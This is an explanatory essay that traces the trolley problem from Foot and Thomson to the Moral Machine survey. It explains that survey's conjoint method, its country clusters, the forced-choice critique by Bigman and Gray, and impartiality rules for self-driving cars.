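# Trolley dilemmas as a way to find out how machines should act, and the limits of adding up preferences

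## From a philosopher's puzzle to a survey method

The trolley problem is a family of thought experiments in moral philosophy. A runaway vehicle is about to kill several people, and someone can save them only by doing something that will kill somebody else. Philosophers have argued over such cases since the 1960s, and psychologists have put them to thousands of people in questionnaires. In the 2010s, researchers began asking the public whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash where somebody has to come to harm. Such crashes seemed likely to happen occasionally, and engineers would have to write the software beforehand. The best-known survey of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. Its makers, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), report in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* that it gathered some 40 million decisions from around the world.

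The questions in these surveys are sacrificial dilemmas, which are hypothetical cases where every option harms someone and the respondent must choose who is harmed. Elicitation means any procedure for finding out what people prefer or judge, and aggregation means combining many people's answers into one result by a fixed rule. People disagree about whether engineers can use elicitation and aggregation together to determine how a machine should act. One difficulty is that philosophers invented the dilemmas for a different purpose.

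### Testing principles with trams

The tram comes from *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, in which the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) set out to test a principle that Catholics invoked in the abortion debate. According to the doctrine of double effect, a person may sometimes cause a harm they foresee but do not aim at, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm on purpose, whether as a goal or as a means.

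Foot compared two cases. In the first, rioters hold five hostages and demand a culprit for some crime, and a judge can save the five by framing and executing an innocent man. In the second, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another, and five men are working on one track and one man on the other. Both cases weigh one life against five, yet Foot assumed that we would tell the driver without hesitation to steer towards the one man, while most of us would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent man.

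The doctrine's explanation is that the judge needs someone to die and the driver does not. If the man on the track found a foothold on the side of the tunnel and survived, the driver would not "leap off and brain him with a crowbar". Foot had once found this sort of argument conclusive, but she came to prefer the principle that the duty not to injure people (a negative duty) is stricter than the duty to help them (a positive duty). On this principle, the driver should injure as few people as he can, because he will injure somebody whatever he does. The judge, however, would be injuring one man to help five others.

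Both principles fit both cases, so Foot needed a case where they lead to different conclusions. In her example, a hospital can save five patients with a certain gas, but making the gas would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom the staff cannot move.

| Case | Double effect | Not injuring outranks helping | Foot's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver steers the tram from five men to one | No objection: the death is a side effect | No objection: injury to one against injury to five | He should steer |
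| Judge frames one man to save five hostages | Forbids it | Forbids it | He may not |
| Doctors divide a scarce drug among five patients and let one die who needs all of it | No objection | No objection: help for five against help for one | They should |
| Hospital makes the gas that saves five and kills one | No objection: the death is a side effect | Forbids it | It may not |

The two principles give different verdicts only in the gas case, where Foot thought the doctrine of double effect was wrong. This method uses verdicts about cases as data to work out which principle accounts for them, and it doesn't require polling anyone.

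The verdicts used as data could also be disputed with reasons. Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic philosopher and a friend of Foot's, replied in the same issue of the journal that she saw nothing wrong with giving the whole dose of the drug to the single patient. She argued that none of the other five could say the doctor owed it to him, so the doctor had wronged none of them.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the problem its name and its most famous variants. *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985) changes Foot's story so that the driver has fainted and a bystander stands next to a switch that will send the trolley onto a side track, where one man is working. If the bystander throws the switch, he kills one person, whereas if he does nothing, he lets five die. Foot's principle that killing one is worse than letting five die implies that he must leave the switch alone. Thomson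 thought he was free to throw it, and concluded that the principle was incomplete.

In another variant, you are on a footbridge above the track, next to a very fat man whose body would stop the trolley if you shoved him over the railing. Everybody to whom Thomson put this case said that you may not shove him. To test whether this is because shoving him uses him as a mere means, Thomson bent the side track back round towards the five, so that the trolley would still reach them if the one man's body did not stop it. The bystander now needs the man to be there, just as the person on the footbridge does, yet Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference. She proposed that people may redirect an existing threat from many to few, provided that the means they use do not violate any serious right of the few. Unlike turning a trolley, shoving a man off a bridge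 violates such a right.

Thomson did ask people for their answers. In one version, a mayor has invited hospital patients to picnic on a disused track, promising that no trolley will ever come down it. The mayor now stands at the switch. Thomson thought he plainly may not send the trolley toward the patients, and she was greatly surprised to meet people who thought he may. She inferred that they took the patients' right to be weaker than she did, and did not ask which view had more support.

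Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, defends the artificiality of such cases because philosophers design them, like scientific experiments, so that one theory permits an act that another forbids. Lillehammer, in *The Trolley Problem* (a later collection of essays with the same title as Thomson's article), explains that the puzzle arises from comparing two cases in which the harms are equal but most people's verdicts differ. A single tragic choice is therefore not yet a trolley problem in the academic sense.

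### From argument to questionnaire

Questionnaires about such dilemmas are older than Foot's tram case. In 1905 Frank Chapman Sharp gave undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin a dilemma in which a railway switchman could divert a train only by sacrificing his own child. But psychologists didn't take up the method seriously until after philosophers had made the cases famous.

Petrinovich, O'Neill and Jorgensen (1993), in *An empirical study of moral intuitions*, gave university students two dilemmas and varied who would die. The answers depended most on whether the victims were human, whether they were Nazis, and whether they were kin. The number of lives mattered less, and the difference between acting and not acting had only a weak effect. Foot and Thomson had kept the people on the tracks interchangeable and varied how the harm came about, but Petrinovich and colleagues also varied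 who suffered it, as did the later surveys about cars. *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions* (Petrinovich and O'Neill, 1996) found that answers also changed somewhat with wording and order. By 2001 psychologists were giving dilemmas to people in brain scanners, and *An fMRI investigation of emotional engagement in moral judgment* (2001) described using the dilemmas "as probes".

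The web made much larger samples possible. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) analysed answers from about 5,000 visitors to a website called the Moral Sense Test. The visitors came from 120 countries, though most were from English-speaking ones. Each read a few short scenarios and said whether an act was morally permissible. In one, a passenger on a runaway train can turn it away from five people and towards one, and 89% said this was permissible. In another, a man on a footbridge can shove a heavy stranger into the train's path, and only 11% said this was permissible.

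Those two cases differ in many ways, so Hauser and colleagues added a matched pair. In both, a man throws a switch and one person dies instead of five. When that person's body stops the train, 56% of respondents allowed the act; when the death is a side effect, 72% did. The gap suggests that people apply something like the doctrine of double effect, though most respondents could not give a justification that explained their own pattern of answers. This is a finding about moral psychology. Hauser and colleagues say that they studied judgements, not conduct, and that artificial cases capture only a fragment of moral thought.

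No philosopher took the 89% to settle what the passenger ought to do. A year later, Thomson adopted the minority view. As Kamm recounts, she imagined a bystander who could also turn the trolley onto himself. Thomson argued that someone who could make the sacrifice a good deed requires should not impose it on a stranger instead, and that nobody is obliged to die for five others. She concluded that a bystander unwilling to die must let the trolley run on, and came to think the same about the ordinary switch case. Kamm believes Thomson's original view was right and uses further cases to defend it.

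Kamm has also argued that a philosopher does better to analyse her own judgements than to conduct "a survey of everyone's judgments". In *Off Her Trolley?*, Norcross (2008) says this is too hasty because of how his own students responded to a trolley case. He described a trolley heading for six people and gave half of each class four options: do nothing, divert it towards three people, block it with a second trolley carrying two, or block it by steering a large man on motorised roller skates into its path. Between 75% and 85% of this half said that using the man on skates was permissible. The other half could only do nothing or use the man on skates, and in every class but one, 65% to 75% of them said that only doing nothing was permissible. Both halves agreed that the two extra options should make no moral difference.

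These were informal classroom polls, but the result is awkward for anyone who trusts either one expert's intuitions or the answers of a large sample. Norcross wants surveys because they can show that an intuition is fragile, not because they can decide the question.

### How cars turned the puzzle into a specification

In 2014 Jason Millar published the tunnel problem. You are riding in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road. Just before a narrow tunnel, a child runs out, trips and falls in the lane. The car can hit and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you. Millar asked how the car should react and who should decide. The Open Roboethics Initiative, a group that polls the public on robots, put both questions to its readers. Of those who answered, 64% said the car should go straight and 36% said it should swerve. When asked who should decide, 44%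 chose the passenger, 33% chose lawmakers and only 12% chose the manufacturer or designer.

Awad and colleagues use a version with larger numbers. A car with failed brakes is about to run over five pedestrians, and can miss them only by swerving into a barrier and killing its one passenger. They observe that engineers and computer scientists are now constantly asked this question, even when their work has nothing to do with it. Ethicists seldom give advice in a form that can be programmed, and engineers seldom describe their systems in terms that ethicists use. Awad and colleagues want social scientists to mediate between the two groups by finding out what the public expects and quantifying it.

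This changes what an answer is for. Thomson used the verdict on the bystander at the switch to reject a principle, whereas an engineer would use a verdict about the tunnel to set a parameter. The question also changes, because Thomson and Hauser and colleagues asked whether an agent *may* do something, not what it should do. Thomson noted that some people think the driver must turn the trolley, while others think only that he may and feel uneasy even about that. These people cannot express that difference in a survey that asks what the car should do and offers two buttons. Such a question is a forced choice, meaning that respondents must pick one of two answers and cannot reply "treat them alike" or "neither".

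*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes, by method, two broad research programmes that could use the results of a dilemma survey. In machine ethics, researchers try to give a machine explicit moral reasoning, so that it can identify the morally relevant features of each option, weigh them, and work out which options are permissible. In value alignment, developers fit a system's behaviour to human feedback, usually without any explicit moral reasoning inside it. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate a system's outputs and training pushes the system towards the ones they favour. Machine ethics researchers could build the survey results into a car as explicit weights on age or number of people, while developers working on value alignment could use the raw answers as training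 data.

The programmes also tend to differ in what they add up. Machine ethicists mostly combine considerations, such as harm and fairness, into one assessment of an act, while alignment researchers mostly combine the preferences or judgements of different people. Baum and Slavkovik discuss the second approach as social-choice AI ethics, after social choice theory, the mathematical study of rules for turning individual rankings or judgements into collective ones. They trace its appeal to the lack of an agreed moral theory. If philosophers cannot settle what is right, the argument goes, machines should reflect what people collectively want.

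### Preference, judgement, value

"What people want" can refer to their preferences, moral judgements or values, and Millar's tunnel can show how these differ. Suppose Ruth is the passenger. She would like the car to protect her, which is a preference. She may also think it wrong for a car to run over a child to save the adult who chose to ride in it. That is a moral judgement, a view that an act or policy is right, wrong or permissible, and here it conflicts with her preference. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan found in 2016 that many people are in roughly this position. If another passenger objected, Ruth might defend her judgement by appealing to the protection of children, or to the fairness of leaving a risk with the person who took it on. Those are values, the standards that people appeal to when they justify choices to one another.

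When Ruth chooses between the two buttons, her answer is a stated preference, meaning what she says she would choose in a hypothetical case. She might act differently if she were driving. If she presses "swerve", she may be expressing her judgement. If she presses "straight on", she may be expressing her wish to live, or a different judgement, such as that a car's first duty is to its passenger. The researcher records only the click, which doesn't show her reason.

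### The survey argument

To get from clicks of this kind to the software in a car, someone has to assume a good deal. Set out in full, the reasoning has five premises:

1. Answers to forced dilemmas report what respondents want machines to do.
2. The dilemmas represent the choices that cars face.
3. The answers can be combined into one rule without losing what matters.
4. The combined preference is a good reason to program the machine that way.
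5. Individuals hold their values before any exchange with others, so that measuring those values and adding them up captures them.

The conclusion is that engineers should program the car to follow the combined preference. Call this the survey argument.

Few authors hold all five premises, and the makers of the Moral Machine do not. Awad and colleagues say they want to know what people believe to be the best course of action "from the comfort of an armchair", which in the terms above is closer to a moral judgement than to a preference. They grant that their scenarios are simplified and that such crashes may be extremely rare, but defend the scenarios as controlled experiments and as a starting point for thinking about how cars distribute smaller risks. They accept premise 4 only in a weak form. They write that policy experts should make the rules, rather than leaving them to a referendum.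 The experts might use public preferences to break a tie, or might overrule them, in which case they should know what public resistance to expect. One purpose of the website was also to get people discussing the question, which is in tension with premise 5.

The full argument still matters because the weaker positions establish less. Someone who gives up premise 4 can still use surveys to learn about the public, but needs other grounds for deciding what the car should do. Giving up premise 5 means accepting that an accurate survey may record opinions that an hour's conversation would have changed.

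Baum and Slavkovik raise a different concern, about the step from premise 3 to premise 4. Before combining the answers, someone must decide whose answers count, how to ask for them and which rule to combine them by. In their view, each of these is a moral decision, and a survey team that treats them as technical is still making moral decisions, but fewer people will notice.

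## How the Moral Machine measured moral preferences

A survey can easily test whether people would rather save five pedestrians than one, or a child rather than an adult. As Awad, Dsouza and colleagues explain in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), testing a dozen such preferences together requires millions of crash scenarios and far more respondents than researchers can recruit for an ordinary survey. So they built a website that people would treat as a game and share with friends, and collected answers from whoever visited.

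### Thirteen crashes a session

In every dilemma on the site, a self-driving car's brakes have suddenly failed, and two pictures show who dies if it stays on course and who dies if it swerves. Each group has between one and five characters. The visitor answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the pictures. Visitors cannot choose to treat the groups alike or to have the car slow down and stop safely. Awad and colleagues left out the safe stop on purpose, so that visitors had to choose between the groups.

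*SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate human answers, reproduces the written description of one case. If the car stays on course, it kills a woman, a boy and a girl on a pedestrian crossing. If it swerves into a concrete barrier, it kills its passengers, who are a woman, an elderly man and an elderly woman. Visitors saw a description like this only if they clicked a button, and otherwise relied on the icons.

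A single click, like Ruth's answer about the tunnel, doesn't show which consideration led to the choice. The researchers therefore varied the features independently across a great many dilemmas.

The Moral Machine used 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, a criminal, doctors, athletes, a dog and a cat. Each session had 13 dilemmas in random order. Two dilemmas tested each of six features (species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status), and the remaining one was completely random. In every dilemma, the software also randomised which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

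When a dilemma tested one feature, the two groups were otherwise closely matched. In a gender dilemma, for instance, one group might have a female doctor and the other a male doctor. In a dilemma about numbers, one group had the same characters as the other, plus one to four more. These rules allowed about 26 million different dilemmas, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

The site opened on 23 June 2016, and the published analysis covers answers up to 20 December 2017. By then 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions, or about 17 each. After a session, visitors could fill in a questionnaire. The researchers analysed the answers of 492,921 people who gave their age, gender, income, education, and political and religious views.

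### Separating the features

Conjoint analysis is a technique for separating the effects of several features that people judge together. Researchers combine features at random into options and ask respondents to choose between whole options. Because the combinations are random, a feature that doesn't affect people's choices should appear about equally often in the chosen and the rejected options.

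The result for each feature is its average marginal component effect (AMCE). This is the average change in the chance that a group is spared when one feature of it changes and all other features vary at random. For age, the formula is:

AMCE = Σ p(c) × [P(spared | younger, c) − P(spared | older, c)]

Here c is one combination of all the other features, such as "pedestrians, crossing legally, in the car's path". The term in square brackets is the gap between how often younger and older groups survive in that combination. The formula multiplies each gap by p(c), the combination's share of all cases, and adds up the results.

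Suppose that visitors decide 20 dilemmas, each between a younger and an older group of the same size, and that the only other feature is which group stands in the car's path. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Group in the car's path | Dilemmas | Younger group spared | Older group spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Older | 10 | 8 | 2 |

Among the groups in the car's path, visitors spared 6 of the 10 younger groups and 2 of the 10 older ones, a gap of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Among the groups out of its path, they spared 8 of 10 younger groups and 4 of 10 older ones, again a gap of 0.4. Each position accounts for half the cases, so the AMCE of being younger is ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.4.

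The same 20 choices also show the effect of inaction. Visitors let the car stay on course in 4 + 8 = 12 dilemmas and made it swerve in 8, so the AMCE of inaction is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

Awad and colleagues did the equivalent with linear regression on about 35 million observations. They had to restrict some comparisons. For example, passengers cannot jaywalk, so they compared passengers with pedestrians only in scenes without a crossing signal.

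The method also assumes that a visitor's answer to a dilemma doesn't depend on which dilemmas came before it or which picture was on the left. The team checked this by calculating the effects separately for each position in a session, from the first dilemma to the thirteenth, and for each side of the screen, and the estimates hardly changed.

### What 0.49 means

The AMCE for age was 0.49, which means a younger group's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an older group's. Every age dilemma set a younger group against an older one, so the two chances add up to 100%. Visitors therefore spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%.

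Neither 49% nor 74.5% is the share of people who think that cars should favour the young. Very different publics would produce the same figure:

- 49% of people always save the younger group, and the other 51% ignore age and so save it half the time.
- 74.5% always save the younger group and 25.5% always save the older one.
- Everybody leans towards the younger group but lets other features override age in a quarter of cases.

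"Young" also included some adults. The younger character in a pair could be a child facing an adult, a child facing an elderly person, or an adult facing an elderly person. Part of the 0.49 therefore comes from people who saved an adult over an elderly person, so it doesn't measure only a preference for saving children.

The size of the effect also depends on the design. Suppose that half of the age dilemmas had set people of the same age against each other. Younger groups would have survived half the time in those dilemmas, and so about 62% of the time overall, compared with 38% for older groups. The AMCE would have fallen to about 0.25 without anyone changing their mind. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that including such pairs on equal terms would halve five of the nine effects, among them those for age and species, and increase the effects of inaction, legality and being a pedestrian.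 The ranking of the effects therefore reflects how the team paired the groups as well as what visitors thought.

### The nine effects

With that caution, these are the nine effects from strongest to weakest:

| Rank | Visitors tended to spare | Rather than | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans | Pets | Equal numbers |
| 2 | More characters | Fewer | Same group with and without extra members |
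| 3 | Younger people | Older people | Equal numbers, same gender |
| 4 | People crossing legally | People crossing illegally | Pedestrians on both sides |
| 5 | Executives | Homeless people | Equal numbers |
| 6 | Fitter people | Less fit people | Equal numbers, same gender |
| 7 | Women and girls | Men and boys | Equal numbers, same type of character |
| 8 | Pedestrians | Passengers | No crossing signals |
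| 9 | Whoever survives if the car stays on course | Whoever survives if it swerves | All dilemmas |

The last effect, at 0.06, is much smaller than the 0.49 for age. Philosophers had built the trolley problem around the difference between doing harm and allowing it, but on this site, whether the car swerved or stayed on course affected people's choices less than anything else the researchers varied.

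"The Moral Machine Experiment" also ranked individual characters, using the completely random dilemmas. A lone girl's chance of being spared was 15 percentage points higher than a lone adult's, and a lone cat's was 16 points lower. Criminals ranked between dogs and cats.

None of the six personal characteristics in the questionnaire reversed the direction of a preference. For instance, men and women both tended to spare female characters, though the tendency was stronger among women.

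### Three clusters of countries

The team worked out each visitor's country from the IP address and kept the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. For each country, they calculated the nine AMCEs and rescaled each one to show how far the country was above or below the average. This made each country a point in nine-dimensional space, where the distance between two points measures how differently the two countries' respondents answered.

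Hierarchical clustering then groups the points from the bottom up. It starts with every country as its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters until only one remains. At each step the team's version, called Ward's method, picks the merger that adds least to the spread within clusters. The sequence of mergers forms a tree, and this tree had three main branches:

- The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
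- The Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin American countries, along with France and several territories with French ties.

The preferences for saving the young and people of high status were both weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Southern countries also favoured women and fit people more than the others did, and had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, use the country scores to test language models that might run social robots, and they point out that a low score indicates a weaker preference, not a rejection. Japan had the weakest preference for saving the larger group among the 117 countries on their scale, but its respondents still tended to save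 it.

Awad and colleagues cut the tree into nine clusters and compared them with the nine regions of the Inglehart–Welzel map, a standard grouping of countries by culture. About 59% of countries belonged to the most common region in their cluster, far more than when the team assigned countries at random. The match was still loose, with Brazil in the same cluster as Poland and Ukraine, and Vietnam in the same cluster as Britain and the United States.

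The team also correlated the preferences with national statistics. They used Spearman's ρ, which is 0 when two rankings of countries are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

| National characteristic | Preference that rises with it | ρ | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Sparing more people | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | Sparing the young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Rule of law | Sparing people who cross legally | 0.30 | 122 |
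| Income inequality | Sparing people of higher status | 0.41 | 98 |

These relationships are moderate, and some of the differences behind them are small. A one-standard-deviation rise in the rule of law was associated with a rise of only 3.4 percentage points in sparing people who cross legally.

Awad and colleagues don't claim to know the causes. To explain the correlation with inequality, they suggest that living among rich and poor may shape people's moral preferences, or that less egalitarian societies tolerate both the inequality and the unequal treatment. But they also say in their supplementary material that high-status people may have been overrepresented among the visitors, especially in unequal countries, in which case the correlation would partly reflect who played the game.

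### Who answered

About 70% of questionnaire respondents were men, and most respondents had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The large number of clicks makes random error negligible (the standard error of the age effect is 0.0008), but it doesn't correct for who chose to visit the site.

The researchers tested how much this mattered by reweighting the American respondents to match census data. They divided people into 300 cells by age, gender, income and education, and gave more weight to those in underrepresented cells. They dropped 20 cells, covering less than 4% of the population, because they had no respondents. Reweighting left the direction and order of the effects unchanged except for the preference for pedestrians over passengers, which was already the second weakest.

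This is decent evidence that the main results don't depend on the surplus of young men, at least in the United States. It cannot show that a 60-year-old woman who plays the Moral Machine thinks like one who doesn't, which Awad and colleagues call a strong assumption. They did not repeat the analysis for the other 129 countries.

Another problem is that the worldwide figures weight countries by how many decisions visitors from each country made. The team considered giving every country equal weight, which would count Luxembourg as much as India, or weighting by population, which would let the largest countries dominate. They thought all three options were justifiable but open to criticism.

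In *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles in the moral machine dilemma*, Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann (2025) showed the original pictures to 34 people in a laboratory while recording their brain activity. This small study replicated most of the original pattern of choices, which gives some reassurance about the website itself. However, the researchers told participants to answer on gut instinct, so the results are little guide to what people would choose after thinking it over.

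### Turning visitors into weights

Recent work mostly reuses the original answers. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the nine worldwide AMCEs as the human standard and measures how far each language model is from it. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) represents each of 137 countries as a single "voter" with a preference vector, a list of 24 weights, one for each morally relevant feature of an outcome. The voter multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and chooses the outcome with the higher total.

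Finding weights for individual people is harder because most visitors answered few dilemmas. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) screens out bots and keeps only visitors who gave between 100 and 500 responses. They are presumably even less typical than the average visitor.

Do fixed weights describe the answers well? Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, tested this on 15.2 million decisions between two groups of pedestrians. Their model gave every type of character a fixed value and added up the values on each side, with penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. It then predicted the chance of sparing the left-hand group from the two totals:

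P(left spared) = e^v(left) / (e^v(left) + e^v(right))

Equal totals give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The model did very well on small samples. On large ones, a neural network with the same information about each dilemma predicted people's choices better, so the fixed values missed some systematic pattern in those choices.

Agrawal and colleagues closed much of the gap by adding terms for whether the two groups differed in age, gender and so on. This suggests that the weight people give to a girl depends partly on who is on the other side. They also found three subtler patterns, including one they call criminal dehumanization, and confirmed them in new experiments. An AMCE is still a correct average when features interact like this, but it doesn't show the interaction.

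Whichever model they fit, researchers treat each visitor as arriving with a set of weights for the features. A visitor might have balanced all nine features or followed a rule such as "always drive straight on", but the data show only a series of clicks, because visitors could not record their reasons. Visitors also chose without hearing from anyone else. Only after 13 dilemmas did the site show them how much each feature had counted in their choices, next to the average for other users, and it did not show anyone's reasons. Because this comparison might have influenced people who played again, Awad and colleagues recalculated the effects using first sessions only, and found the same directions in the same order.

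## What forced choices reveal and what they miss

The first premise of the survey argument is that answers to forced dilemmas show what respondents want machines to do. Visitors to the Moral Machine who thought a car should ignore people's gender and age had no way to say so. This hardly matters if only a few people hold that view, but if most do, the site recorded something other than what its visitors wanted.

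### Adding a third answer

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain eight questions about how to program self-driving cars. The samples roughly matched each country's population. Each question isolated one feature from the Moral Machine, though the study left out the choice between humans and pets. About half the participants had to pick one of two programs, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The others could also choose to have the car treat the lives of men and women equally.

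When participants had only two options, they answered much as visitors to the website had, and 87.7% chose to save women over men. When a third option allowed equal treatment, 97.9% chose to treat men and women equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving more people or fewer.

The two gender figures can be consistent. Someone who would rather ignore gender but has to choose can fall back on any slight leaning. Bigman and Gray asked about gender with nothing else in the scene, so even a leaning too weak to outweigh any other consideration could settle the answer. On the Moral Machine, where people weighed gender against other features, it ranked seventh out of nine. The 87.7% therefore measures how many people lean towards women when forced to choose, and is very weak evidence of how much they care about gender.

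In another study, Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car decided only by structural features, such as how many people would die and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also used personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car won 89.9% of the votes. However, this was itself a forced choice, and it bundled the personal features together, so participants could not vote for a car that protected children but ignored wealth.

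Bigman and Gray also ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The combined answers might have revealed a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean people want cars that discriminate by race. Bigman and Gray think the same is true of age, gender and status. People who discriminate in practice often sincerely endorse equality, and a forced choice can reveal their bias without letting them choose equal treatment.

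### The reply from the Moral Machine team

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who made the website, accepted that the way researchers measure preferences can change the result. But in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), they objected that the third option had an unfair advantage because it was the only one that didn't mention killing. It said the car would "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally", but it would be just as accurate to say that the car kills children and elderly people indiscriminately.

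Bigman and Gray had anticipated this. They repeated the three-option version with 843 Americans and reworded the third answer so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Awad and colleagues compared the two versions and found that support for the equality option had fallen by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, a large effect for a change of wording. The effect varied by question. On gender, support fell only from 97.9% to 92.6%, and large majorities still wanted cars to ignore fitness and status. On legality, the equality option lost its majority, and 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

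Awad and colleagues also pointed out that nothing had forced visitors to use age. A visitor who thought cars should ignore age could have ignored it in every picture, for instance by always keeping the car on course. If millions had done this, the AMCE for age would have been close to zero instead of 0.49. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks the site entirely created the preference for the young. But visitors would have had to think of such a policy themselves and stick to it through 13 pictures of children and old people, which is a lot to expect.

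The team had better evidence in some unpublished data. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each feature. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and a visitor could leave it in the middle to value both equally. Since the midpoint had no label, its wording couldn't make it attractive. The final positions for 585,531 users fell into three groups:

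- Users confirmed the strong preferences for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and people crossing legally over people crossing illegally. The most common setting for these was not the midpoint.
- The most common setting was the midpoint for gender, fitness, inaction, and pedestrians against passengers. These had also been weak in the dilemmas.
- For social status, users had favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas but set the slider to equality.

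Awad and colleagues interpret the result for status as an implicit bias that users would be unhappy to see a car act on. Bigman and Gray had made a similar point about all the personal features. The two teams disagree less about gender and fitness than the exchange suggests, because the most common answer in both sets of data is to ignore those two features.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about age, which the sliders don't test cleanly. Each slider started at a position the software had estimated from the user's clicks, so a user who had just saved several children found it already set towards the baby. The team checked the users who had moved each slider and found the same pattern, but their sliders had also started at estimated positions. The users were also volunteers from a website, whereas Bigman and Gray's main samples were built to resemble two national populations.

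### Impartiality needs a rule

Suppose an engineer accepts that cars should treat people equally. A car is heading for a woman and can avoid her only by swerving into a man. What should it do?

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that "equality" is the wrong word for what people in these studies want. They prefer "impartiality", which they take from the philosopher Bernard Gert in a purely negative sense. A choice is impartial if a certain kind of consideration has no influence on it, and here the excluded considerations are the victims' personal characteristics. An impartial car doesn't hit the man because he is a man, but the engineer still has to give it a rule for where to steer. Several rules would do:

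| Rule | Woman ahead, man to the side | Three people ahead, one to the side |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction: stay on course | The woman dies | Three die |
| Random choice | Each has a 50% chance of dying | Three die or one dies, with equal chances |
| Alternation | The woman dies this time, a man next time | Three die this time, one next time |
| Save the most lives | No answer | One dies |

All of these rules are impartial, but they don't all give the man and the woman the same chance of surviving. Under the rule of inaction, the woman dies because she happened to be in the way. Someone could want cars to ignore gender and still think that unfair.

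Engineers may also need to combine rules. Paulo and colleagues imagine a car that will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. Inaction would kill both, and a random choice among the three paths might too. Saving the most lives requires swerving but doesn't determine the direction. A sensible program would first rule out the path that kills both and then choose at random between the other two.

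To see whether the rule matters to people, Paulo and colleagues gave 102 participants nine dilemmas each. The victims were a man and a woman, a doctor and a homeless person, or a child and an elderly person. For each pair, participants could save either person or choose an impartial rule, which was inaction in one version, random choice in another and alternation in the third. Participants chose the rule 76% of the time when it was inaction, 67% when it was random choice and 61% when it was alternation. Inaction may appeal to people because nobody has to decide to kill a particular person.

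The choice of victims made a bigger difference. Participants took the impartial option 90% of the time for gender and 74% for status, but only 41% for age. In the other 59% of the age dilemmas, they chose to save the child. Set beside the earlier studies, the age figure shows how much depends on what the third option is:

| Third option | Chose it for gender | Chose it for age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally (Bigman and Gray, main study) | 97.9% | 77.3% |
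| Decide without considering personal features (Bigman and Gray, reworded) | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a stated impartial rule (Paulo and colleagues) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

Paulo and colleagues think the framing probably explains the difference. Their participants had to accept a particular rule and its consequences, whereas Bigman and Gray had left open what equal treatment would involve. The sample was small, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, the gender result largely answers the complaint about the missing word "kill", because the impartial option in the alternation version explicitly described the killing of both victims, and people mostly still wanted the car to ignore gender.

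Awad and colleagues want surveys partly so that manufacturers can avoid accidents that offend the public. Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara therefore measured the offence directly, in work published in 2021. Participants were more outraged by cars that deliberately killed members of a particular group than by cars that killed at random, even when the victims came from a group the participants did not favour. A manufacturer that programmed cars to sacrifice the old, as the forced choices favoured, could anger the people whose answers it had followed. De Freitas and Cikara concluded that people prefer random choice. Paulo and colleagues suggest instead that people liked random choice because it was impartial, and that it was the only impartial option available.

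Some people prefer a random choice even when it could harm more people. *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which students earned money through a tedious task. Some of them then had to cancel either one person's earnings or two people's, or let a computer choose between those outcomes with equal probability. When real money was at stake, 48% cancelled one person's earnings and 46% let the computer choose. Among students who knew that nobody would lose anything, the figures were 56% and 35%. Each group had only about 50 students, so the difference between them may be due to chance. In both groups, at least a third let the computer choose when they could have made sure that only one person lost earnings. A survey with only two options would have forced them to choose one of the outcomes themselves.

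People can also prefer one procedure but think another is right. The survey of 330 people in *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?* found that slightly more of them preferred machines to decide by ethical rules, yet they judged random decisions the most just. Ruth's preference also differed from her moral judgement in the tunnel, and adding a third button doesn't remove that difference.

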